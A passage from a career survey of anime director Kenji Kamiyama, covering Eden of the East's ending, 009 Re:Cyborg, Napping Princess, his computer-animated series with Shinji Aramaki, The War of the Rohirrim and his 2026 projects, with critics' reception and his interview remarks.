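According to Santos (2010) in *Eden of the East Focus Panel*, Kamiyama was blunter at a convention in America, where he called the younger generation "lost" and said it lacked serious goals. Mr. Outside represented the outside push that Kamiyama believed NEETs needed. He also thought digital communication had given them new kinds of stress. Some NEETs had written to him that after watching the series they had finally applied for jobs or found new aims, which he took as a sign that his message was getting through. That summer he also told 91.8 The Fan's *Tempest’s Downpour* (2010) that people with power, money and position should use them to improve the world, an idea close to the message on Takizawa's phone.

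The series is fairer to the young than Kamiyama was in these interviews. Neither Saki nor Yuki lacks motivation. Saki is willing to work but does badly at a job interview. Yuki, who fires the first missiles, has worked hard for years to support his sick parents and has nothing to show for it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Eden of the East* describes its subject as economic stagnation, the political weight of an ageing population and the exclusion of younger people, which fits what happens on screen better than apathy does.

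By 2017 Kamiyama thought the problem had changed. He told Full Frontal that the people he had portrayed were now between 25 and 30 and had felt like an excluded minority when the series was on air. Those who came after them, he said, had formed a community of their own. Because they belonged somewhere, they did not need society to accept them, and they did not think of themselves as shut-ins. He gave no evidence for this, but he no longer demanded, as he had in 2010, that the young find a purpose the rest of society would recognise.

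### How the story ends

The studio had planned a second season but decided that two films would suit the story better. *The King of Eden* opened in November 2009. *Paradise Lost* was due in January 2010 but grew longer and came out in March. In the first film, Saki finds Takizawa in New York, where he has lost his memory again after asking Juiz to make him "king of Japan". Another player has turned him into a folk hero and spread a rumour that he is the late prime minister's illegitimate son. Mononobe tries to win the game by firing missiles at the lorries that carry other players' copies of Juiz.

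In *Paradise Lost*, Takizawa returns to Japan and confronts Mononobe, who wants to win the game and take control of the government. Takizawa finally addresses the whole country by phone. Posing as a terrorist, he urges people to change society and sends each of them one yen. Mr. Outside is an old businessman who has been working as a taxi driver and chose nearly all the players from his passengers. He then declares all the players winners and erases their memories of the game. Takizawa keeps his memories and drives off with Mr. Outside to discuss what to do next.

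Few critics liked how the game ended. Santos, in *Eden of the East*, called the result a "formulaic cop-out", although he gave *Paradise Lost* an A overall and admired its ideas and animation. Ani-Gamers' *Eden of the East the Movie I* was harsher about the first film. It praised the accuracy of the New York streets, down to the taxi logos, but found the second bout of amnesia lazy and the villains either absent or harmless, and doubted whether Kamiyama could tie up a complicated story of his own. Gay, in *EDEN OF THE EAST Feature Films*, thought the revelations suited the series as a whole, but expected many fans to be disappointed and noted long stretches in which the characters discuss their next move. The *Encyclopedia* acknowledges that Japan's problems have no easy solution, but does not accept this as an excuse for the lack of a climax.

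That last objection is the fairest. It makes sense for everyone to win, since a single saviour's victory would have contradicted what Kamiyama wanted to tell his audience, and one yen each is a good joke about responsibility. But it is a weak ending to a thriller, because the old man simply cancels the deadly rules that Kamiyama had spent 11 episodes setting up.

Critics liked the television series. Carl Kimlinger, who had found *Solid State Society* bloodless and said he was no fan of the director, gave the first episode full marks. The series won the television prize at the Animation Kobe festival. The first DVD sold a modest 4,394 copies in its opening week, though the Blu-ray released the same day did better in its own chart.

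### *009 Re:Cyborg*

Kamiyama's next film was a new version of Shotaro Ishinomori's manga *Cyborg 009*, which began in 1964. In the manga, a criminal organisation turns nine people from different countries into cyborgs against their will, and they rebel and go on to fight for world peace. According to Tokyo Otaku Mode, the studio wanted Kamiyama to work with Oshii again, writing the script while Oshii directed, but when it adopted Kamiyama's script he took over the directing too. Kamiyama suspected that *Ghost in the Shell* was a realistic descendant of *Cyborg 009*, with a team of specialists who choose their equipment instead of having it forced on them, though he had never asked Shirow.

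Ishinomori had died without finishing a story in which gods set out to destroy humanity because humans are the source of evil. Kamiyama told Sci-Fi London that nobody could do anything new with the characters until someone dealt with the unfinished story. In the Japanese publicity, this became "We can't start until we finish".

*009 Re:Cyborg* opened in Japan in October 2012. It begins in 2013, after people around the world have started blowing up skyscrapers on the orders of something they call "His Voice". The team of cyborgs has scattered since the Cold War, partly because their old patron cannot afford to maintain them. Jet, the American, works for the National Security Agency, and the British member has joined MI6. Joe, the Japanese hero, cannot age and is tormented by living as a permanent high-school student. Kamiyama confirmed in Production I.G's *Interview with Kenji Kamiyama (2)*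 that he meant this as a comment on Japan's young people. It continues the concerns of *Eden* in a different form. The attacks reach Dubai because it had the world's tallest building when Kamiyama was writing.

In an interview with Den of Geek, Kamiyama denied that the falling towers carried an anti-capitalist message. He said politics was only a way into the story, and his real subject was whether humanity has a common idea of justice and how people should respond if God wanted to destroy them. He had made a similar denial about *Blood*. The later denial is hard to accept completely, since he told Tokyo Otaku Mode that Joe and Jet confront each other as a Japanese and an American. Joe does nothing, in keeping with a defence-only policy, while Jet means well but serves a country that others see as an evil empire.

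Kamiyama also wanted the film to be in stereoscopic 3D, which shows each eye a slightly different picture and is much easier to produce with computer models than with drawings. But he wanted the models to look drawn. In Production I.G's *Interview with Kenji Kamiyama (4)*, he explains that computer animation can show 24 different images a second, but he cut this to eight, the usual number in hand-drawn work. He avoided relying on motion capture, the recording of actors' movements, because he wanted to remove information rather than add it.

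Smaller adjustments also helped, Kamiyama said in Otaku News' *An Interview With Anime Director Kenji Kamiyama* (2013). Computers draw outlines of even thickness, so the staff varied the thickness to resemble pencil lines. They made the shadow on a face move with the face, as in a drawing, instead of following the light. Gato Aso, who had worked on *Moribito*, redesigned the cast with smaller heads and realistic hands, since anime's usual proportions look wrong next to a solid car. At first each computer animator had a different idea of what "hand-drawn" meant, and Kamiyama had to lecture them on basics such as how many images to use for moving lips.

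He enjoyed the new way of working. With drawings, he usually met the animators once at the start and then left them to work alone, but now he could sit beside them at a monitor and try out camera angles, lighting and acting. But someone had to build a model of every object in the film, and in stereoscopic 3D even a tiny mistake is painful to look at. He told Sci-Fi London that fewer and fewer animators could draw, and that he would be sad if their work disappeared because each person's line has its own power. He predicted to Den of Geek that most Japanese animation would continue to be drawn by hand, although most of his own later series were not.

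Den of Geek called the film a "stunning feature debut", although Kamiyama had already directed the two *Eden* films. The site's interviewer admired the film's mixture of clean, drawn-looking characters and Hollywood scale. Kamiyama expected the religious theme to put off some newcomers.

He told the same interviewer that he would like a young director to turn the film into a television series, as he had followed Oshii's film with *Stand Alone Complex*. Something similar happened with *Cyborg 009: Call of Justice* (2016), which came out as both a three-part film and a 12-part series. Kamiyama was chief director, and Kodai Kakimoto, a unit director on *009 Re:Cyborg*, directed it.

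### *Napping Princess*

*Call of Justice* involved Signal.MD, a new studio owned by Production I.G's parent company. Signal.MD specialised in digital production and in animation for children and families, according to Yatta-Tachi's *Hi, We’re The Staff of Napping Princess*. It also made Kamiyama's next film, *Napping Princess* (known in some countries as *Ancien and the Magic Tablet*), which opened in Japan in March 2017. This was his first family film, and according to Anime News Network (2017), it began with the idea of a film one could show to one's daughter.

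Yoshiki Sakurai, who had written for *Stand Alone Complex* as a student, was now Kamiyama's producer. He told Full Frontal that he appointed no designers at the start because he wanted to keep the film's look open for as long as possible. Seven people submitted concept art, including Christophe Ferreira, a French artist whose drawings Sakurai had seen on Facebook and chosen because they were so unlike Kamiyama's world. Sakurai said that Kamiyama prefers everyone to think together rather than ordering people around, so artists need to do more than draw well.

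The heroine, Kokone, is a high-school student who keeps falling asleep and dreaming of Heartland, a kingdom whose ruler is obsessed with cars. His daughter, Princess Ancien, can bring machines to life with a magic tablet, and a giant monster is threatening the kingdom. In the waking world, the 2020 Tokyo Olympics are days away. The police arrest Kokone's father, a mechanic, on suspicion of stealing data from a car company. The data is self-driving software that Kokone's late mother began and her father completed. The company has promised driverless cars for the opening ceremony but cannot get them to work, and one of its executives wants the father's tablet.

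Kokone runs off with the tablet, and the two worlds start to affect each other. She finds out that the company's chairman is her grandfather, who had rejected her mother's plans, and that Heartland comes from a bedtime story her father used to tell, in which the princess is her mother. The chairman, an old man who will not listen to the young, could have come from *Eden of the East*, but here he is a relative, and the family can make peace with him.

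Zoom Japan's *The importance of family ties* called family an unexpected theme for Kamiyama but said he had treated it with great originality. The theme was less of a departure than it seemed, since much of *Moribito* is about a woman raising someone else's child. Cinema Crazed liked the film as a sweet story about grief and growing up. Little White Lies' *Napping Princess* described it as a deliberate attempt to reach younger viewers and mentioned its two cute companions.

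## Computer-animated series and foreign franchises, 2018–2026

After *Napping Princess*, Kamiyama made most of his series with Shinji Aramaki, who had begun as a designer of machines for television animation. In 2004 Aramaki adapted *Appleseed*, another of Masamune Shirow's manga, as a computer-animated film using motion capture. He then founded Sola Digital Arts, a studio for this kind of work, with the producers Joseph Chou and Shigehito Kawada. Between 2019 and 2023 he and Kamiyama released *Ultraman*, *Ghost in the Shell: SAC_2045* and *Blade Runner: Black Lotus*, mainly for American streaming services and channels.

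### Working with Shinji Aramaki

The partnership grew partly out of a dinner at the Yubari film festival, where Aramaki met Mitsuhisa Ishikawa of Production I.G. The studio was already planning a new *Ghost in the Shell*, and Aramaki asked to direct it. Asahara's *The Compatibility of Shirow’s Works With 3D CG According to Shinji Aramaki* (2024) reports that Ishikawa asked Aramaki whether he would direct it alone, and that Aramaki, sensing that a yes would hurt his chances, said he wanted to work with Kamiyama, whom he already knew.

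Kamiyama and Aramaki divided the work according to their strengths. Kamiyama planned the whole story and led the writing, consulting Aramaki on individual scripts. Aramaki, who said he was "not all that great at emphasizing a theme in a script", was more involved in turning the scripts into scenes. They had equal authority over the designs and everything after the storyboards, and checked each part together.

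Kamiyama had avoided motion capture on *009 Re:Cyborg* because he wanted to remove information from the image, but Aramaki believed in it. The two directors told Hogg (2020), in *GHOST IN THE SHELL Anime Revival Features ‘New Look’ in 3D CG*, that most computer animators still saw motion capture as a tool for action scenes, while Aramaki wanted it above all for acting. Aramaki had found little support in the industry, but he thought Kamiyama would agree because Kamiyama's stories depended on their scripts and his characters already behaved like live actors.

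For *SAC_2045* the team auditioned more than 200 people and chose six to perform the main characters' movements throughout the series. The six learned to handle guns and move as a platoon. They paused more than the storyboards allowed, so episodes meant to last 22 minutes usually ran three or four minutes over, and the directors once had to cut eight minutes. Because the backgrounds were also digital models, the directors could choose the camera angle after the performance. Aramaki might plan a full-body shot and then switch to a close-up of the character's hands. Kamiyama now made many of his decisions after the acting, as a live-action director does in the editing room.

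*Ultraman* was released first, on Netflix in April 2019. The original *Ultraman* (1966) was a live-action television series about a giant alien hero. Kamiyama and Aramaki adapted a later manga by Eiichi Shimizu and Tomohiro Shimoguchi, in which the original hero's teenage son, Shinjiro, inherits some of his powers and fights at human size in an armoured suit. The armour made the story a sensible choice for computer animation, since metal does not have to look drawn. The series ran for three seasons and ended in 2023.

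### *SAC_2045*

Netflix released *SAC_2045* in two 12-episode seasons, in April 2020 and May 2022. Asahara, in the introduction to his December 2024 interview with Kamiyama, describes the series' future as "retuned", with the characters, setting and cases changed to make them easier for a modern audience to follow. Kamiyama thought Shirow's manga was open enough for this. He told Asahara that he might have turned down a television series of *Appleseed*, because that manga's story reaches a full conclusion.

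The biggest change is economic. After a worldwide crash called the Synchronized Global Default, and with artificial intelligence developing very quickly, the great powers have settled into a "Sustainable War", a planned conflict that they maintain as a kind of industry. Section 9 no longer exists when the story begins. Kusanagi and most of her old team are mercenaries in a ruined California, and they seem to enjoy the work. Togusa, the family man of the earlier series, is divorced and works for a private security firm. On secret orders from the prime minister, their former chief, Daisuke Aramaki, reunites them to hunt "post-humans", people who have suddenly acquired extraordinary intelligence and can hack almost anything and dodge bullets.

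The story eventually traces both the crash and the post-humans to an American artificial intelligence built to manage the war. According to Production I.G's summary, most people in this world do not yet see extinction caused by AI as an imminent threat. Kamiyama returned to this idea in a March 2026 conversation with Mamoru Oshii, saying that if AI came to dominate humanity, people might no longer be able to recognise that it had.

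In the same conversation, which Fujimura recorded, he was disappointed with real AI. He used it a little, though not for work, and thought it had become "a highly sophisticated search tool". He had hoped for a machine that would declare itself a life form or ask for political asylum, as the Puppet Master does in Oshii's film. His description is too narrow for the AI systems of 2026, which also wrote software and carried out long tasks on their own. But his view explains why the AI in *SAC_2045* acts through people who have their own plans.

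The most important post-human is Takashi Shimamura, a 14-year-old schoolboy. He is the presumed creator of Think Pol, a program that lets internet users condemn and attack someone together. The name comes from the Thought Police in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Think Pol is a harsher version of the stand alone complex, because people still act separately but software now combines their anger. The first season stops when Togusa disappears while investigating the boy's past, and viewers waited two years to find out what had happened to him. Aramaki told Asahara that he and Kamiyama had intended to make all 24 episodes at once and had not expected the season to break off as it did.

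The second season takes place mostly in the ruins of Tokyo, where Shimamura has gathered refugees who call themselves "N". American special forces arrive to stop him, and a hijacked nuclear submarine threatens to start a much larger war. Shimamura responds by creating a world that mixes fiction and reality, so that people can go on with their lives while also living the ones they want. In the last scene, Kusanagi can restore the old world by pulling out the plug connected to him, or she can leave the plug in, and the series does not show which she chooses.

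Oshii thought Kamiyama's Kusanagi would pull the plug, but Kamiyama told him that, in his mind, she did not. Oshii's guess fits the earlier works better. In *Solid State Society*, Section 9 stopped the Puppeteer from taking children for their own good, and Shimamura's scheme is a much larger case of someone deciding what is good for everyone else. But throughout *2nd Gig*, Kamiyama had also looked without success for a way to end a war in a story, and Shimamura offers peace. Since Kamiyama kept his answer off the screen, it is best treated as his opinion of the character rather than the missing end of the plot.

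The look of the series put off many viewers, especially fans of the drawn version. They complained that the characters were smooth and doll-like and compared them to video game figures. Some of what they disliked was deliberate. The directors wanted bodies with human proportions, and clothes and vehicles that could exist, so that nothing would distract from the story. The Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov spent more than a year on the characters, with weekly meetings. His Kusanagi is shorter and looks younger than before. Aramaki asked for the change in height because a supermodel's build made her expression hard to see in full-body shots. The modelling team wanted her to be cute and expected newer fans to like her.

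The result is awkward because a large-eyed illustration moves like a trained adult actor. Aramaki conceded to Asahara that computer animation cannot surpass the appeal of hand-drawn lines and looks old sooner. The method worked better for movement. The actors playing Section 9 moved with similar restraint, as professionals with the same training would, which made the post-humans stand out. During the writing, Kamiyama kept saying that nobody could convincingly show a human dodging bullets, then told Aramaki it was his job to make it work. The action coordinator suggested a video of someone doing a strange dance, and Aramaki found the solution there. A film version, *The Last Human*, opened on 23 November 2023, according to the manga's publisher, Kodansha.

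### *Black Lotus*, *Eien no 831* and a *Star Wars* short

*Blade Runner: Black Lotus* (2021–22) has 13 episodes and is set in Los Angeles in 2032, between the two *Blade Runner* films. A young woman, Elle, wakes without her memory and finds that she can fight. She is a replicant, an artificial human, and sets out to kill the rich men who had her made so that they could hunt her for sport. Takizawa in *Eden of the East* also had to solve the mystery of his lost memory, but he was free to decide what sort of person he would be, whereas Elle finds that someone else has decided this for her. In this she has more in common with the replicants of the films than with Kamiyama's other leads.

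In 2021 Kamiyama also wrote and directed "The Ninth Jedi" for *Star Wars: Visions*, a Disney+ anthology in which Japanese studios told their own *Star Wars* stories. The Jedi have almost died out, and a ruler invites the survivors to a temple, promising them new lightsabers. Hunters seize the swordsmith who made the weapons, so his daughter Kara has to deliver them. Each blade takes its colour from the person holding it, and most of the guests' blades glow red, revealing them as disguised Sith, the Jedi's enemies. Kamiyama had often written about people hiding behind false identities in his earlier work.

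Kamiyama's own television film *Eien no 831* ("Eternal 831"), which the satellite broadcaster WOWOW showed in January 2022, is closer to *Eden of the East*. Its hero is a student in a troubled near-future Japan who delivers newspapers to pay for his education. Time stops around him when he is angry. He meets a girl with the same power, whose brother exploits it to commit crimes. The 831 in the title stands for 31 August, traditionally the last day of the school summer holidays.

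### *The War of the Rohirrim*

Kamiyama's largest foreign project was *The Lord of the Rings: The War of the Rohirrim* (2024). New Line Cinema, the company behind Peter Jackson's films of J. R. R. Tolkien's novel, announced it in June 2021 and rushed it to keep the film rights to Tolkien's books. Kamiyama and Chou came to it from *Black Lotus*. Philippa Boyens, a co-writer of Jackson's films and a producer of this one, insisted on a story about Rohan, the kingdom of horsemen. Jeffrey Addiss and Will Matthews wrote the first script. Boyens then asked her daughter, Phoebe Gittins, and Gittins's writing partner, Arty Papageorgiou, to rewrite it.

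They had only an appendix to the novel to work from. It tells how King Helm Hammerhand and his two sons died in a war, and mentions a daughter without naming her or saying what became of her. In the film she is called Héra and is the main character. A lord named Freca tries to force a marriage between her and his son Wulf, her childhood friend. Helm fights Freca and accidentally kills him with a single blow. Years later Wulf returns with an army, kills both of Helm's sons and besieges the survivors in a fortress through the winter. Helm slips out at night to kill his enemies with his bare hands, and freezes to death on his feet while covering Héra's escape. She puts on an old bridal dress and challenges Wulf to single combat so that her people can get away through a secret passage. Her cousin Fréaláf arrives with Helm's armour and scares off the besiegers, and Héra kills Wulf. Fréaláf becomes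 king, and Héra rides off to look for adventure.

Kamiyama suggested Æthelflæd as a historical model for Héra, since the writers did not want to invent the character entirely themselves. Æthelflæd, the daughter of Alfred the Great, ruled the English kingdom of Mercia in the early tenth century and led its defence against the Vikings. She was a good choice because Tolkien also drew on such figures, and she gave the writers a woman who organises a defence instead of the "warrior princess" they thought had become a cliché. Unlike Æthelflæd, Héra has no wish to govern after the war.

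Kamiyama also wanted to show how an army lays siege to a citadel, and he steered the script towards the claustrophobic and frightening side of war. He was interested in the old grievances that lead Wulf's people, the Dunlendings, to attack Rohan. This interest is typical of him, but little of it shows in Wulf's character. Maya Phillips, who mostly liked the film, described Wulf in *The New York Times* as a one-dimensional villain bent on revenge.

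The film is hand-drawn, but Kamiyama prepared for the drawing with methods he had used with Aramaki. Actors first performed every scene in motion capture. The staff turned the performances into rough three-dimensional animation in Unreal Engine, software made for video games, where Kamiyama chose the camera angles and movements. The animators then drew the scenes by hand, using the digital figures as a reference. Kamiyama did not let them trace the figures, a technique called rotoscoping. On *009 Re:Cyborg* he had tried to make computer models look like drawings, but here he used models as an aid to drawing, which kept the actors' fluid movement without the audience having to accept digital faces.

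Even so, the film was hard to finish. Horses are notoriously difficult to animate, and a story about Rohan needs many of them. The producers had first imagined a 90-minute film, but it grew to 134 minutes, and more than 60 companies helped animate it. Chou called it the most difficult project he and Kamiyama had worked on. He said a hand-drawn feature normally takes five to seven years. This one took a little over three, from the start of animation in 2021 to completion in October 2024.

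*The War of the Rohirrim* cost US$30 million and earned $20.7 million worldwide, of which cinemas kept a share. In the United States it opened in fifth place with $4.6 million, below forecasts of $6–7 million. Warner Bros. released it online only two weeks later. Reviews were mixed, with 48 per cent of 146 critics on Rotten Tomatoes liking the film. The site's summary praised the spectacle but criticised the clichéd characters and uneven animation.

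Kamiyama gave his own explanation two years later in *神山健治監督インタビュー* (2026), an interview with WebNewtype, the website of a Japanese anime magazine. He said the film had opened in more than 3,000 American cinemas without enough publicity for a release that size. But he had noticed a deeper problem while finishing it in New Zealand, when he saw the trailer play in a cinema. The audience cheered at the prospect of more *Lord of the Rings*, then visibly lost interest when they realised it was animated. On opening day, he found an online post by a woman who had gone to see the film with her brother, a fan of the series, and had not dared to tell him it was animated. Kamiyama concluded that anime was gaining fans around the world but they did not yet overlap with the audience for live-action films, so neither group came.

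This explains the opening weekend well, because people who stay home on the first night have not yet heard from friends that a film is disappointing. It explains the whole failure less convincingly, because it leaves out the reviews and the competition from *Moana 2*, *Wicked* and *Gladiator II*. Jackson's fans might have forgiven the animation if critics had praised the story.

### The *Ninth Jedi* series and the state of the industry

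Kamiyama saw some of the same resistance in the response to his next big franchise work, *Star Wars: Visions Presents – The Ninth Jedi*, a series that continues the 2021 short. In November 2026, just after it began on Disney+, he told WebNewtype that its Rotten Tomatoes score was very high, but that many viewers had commented that they wanted the same story in live action. He wondered whether people thought of his works as using animation without being "anime".

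Kamiyama directed the 2021 short himself, although a caption in Fujimura's article lists him as its supervising director. That title probably belongs to the series, where he shared the work more widely. Mitsuyasu Sakai, a science-fiction writer who had left Japan to study film at the University of Southern California, wrote the script.

That November, the Aichi-Nagoya International Animation Film Festival gave Kamiyama an all-night retrospective, combining *The War of the Rohirrim* with selected episodes of *Stand Alone Complex*. The episodes included the one in which a Tachikoma runs away, according to 好みぃ (2026) in *監督・神山健治氏のオールナイト＆トークイベントが開催決定*. The festival also announced a talk by Kamiyama and Sakai on anime, the future and technology. Kamiyama said beforehand that he wanted to ask why Sakai had gone back to studying film while Kamiyama was learning by directing. He was grateful for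 the attention, since he had mostly worked in television and had little to do with festivals. He also felt that audiences no longer cared much who made what they watched, and Christopher Nolan was about the only director whose name he still heard.

He was angrier about money. In an interview with the Japanese website Futaman before the festival, he said it was frustrating to hear people call the government's campaign to promote Japanese culture abroad, "Cool Japan", a failure when "none of the money made it to us". Amber V (2026) reported the interview in English in *It's frustrating to hear that Cool Japan has failed*. The article adds that anime is earning record revenue worldwide, but the industry faces labour shortages and rising production costs, and too little of the profit reaches the people who make it. Some call this a "profitless boom". Kamiyama's complaint carries some weight because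 he had spent the previous seven years on the kind of work that is supposed to bring foreign money to Japanese studios.

His next series is *Mobile Suit Gundam RG XARX-ZERO* (pronounced "Alex Zero"), due on television in April 2027. AUTOMATON's *ガンダム最新作「RG XARX-ZERO（アレックスゼロ）」神山健治監督インタビュー* (2026) names him as both director and head of series composition, the two jobs he held on *Stand Alone Complex*, and connects the series' world with that of a new game, *Gundam Rogue Orbit*. He told WebNewtype that he had always been able to picture himself making *Star Wars* but had never imagined working on *Gundam*. He felt great pressure and struggled to decide how to approach it, then discovered during production that he loved *Gundam* more than he had realised. He had also persuaded someone he badly wanted to work with, whom he could not yet name, to join him, and said that seeing this person's work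 had made him feel like a member of the audience.
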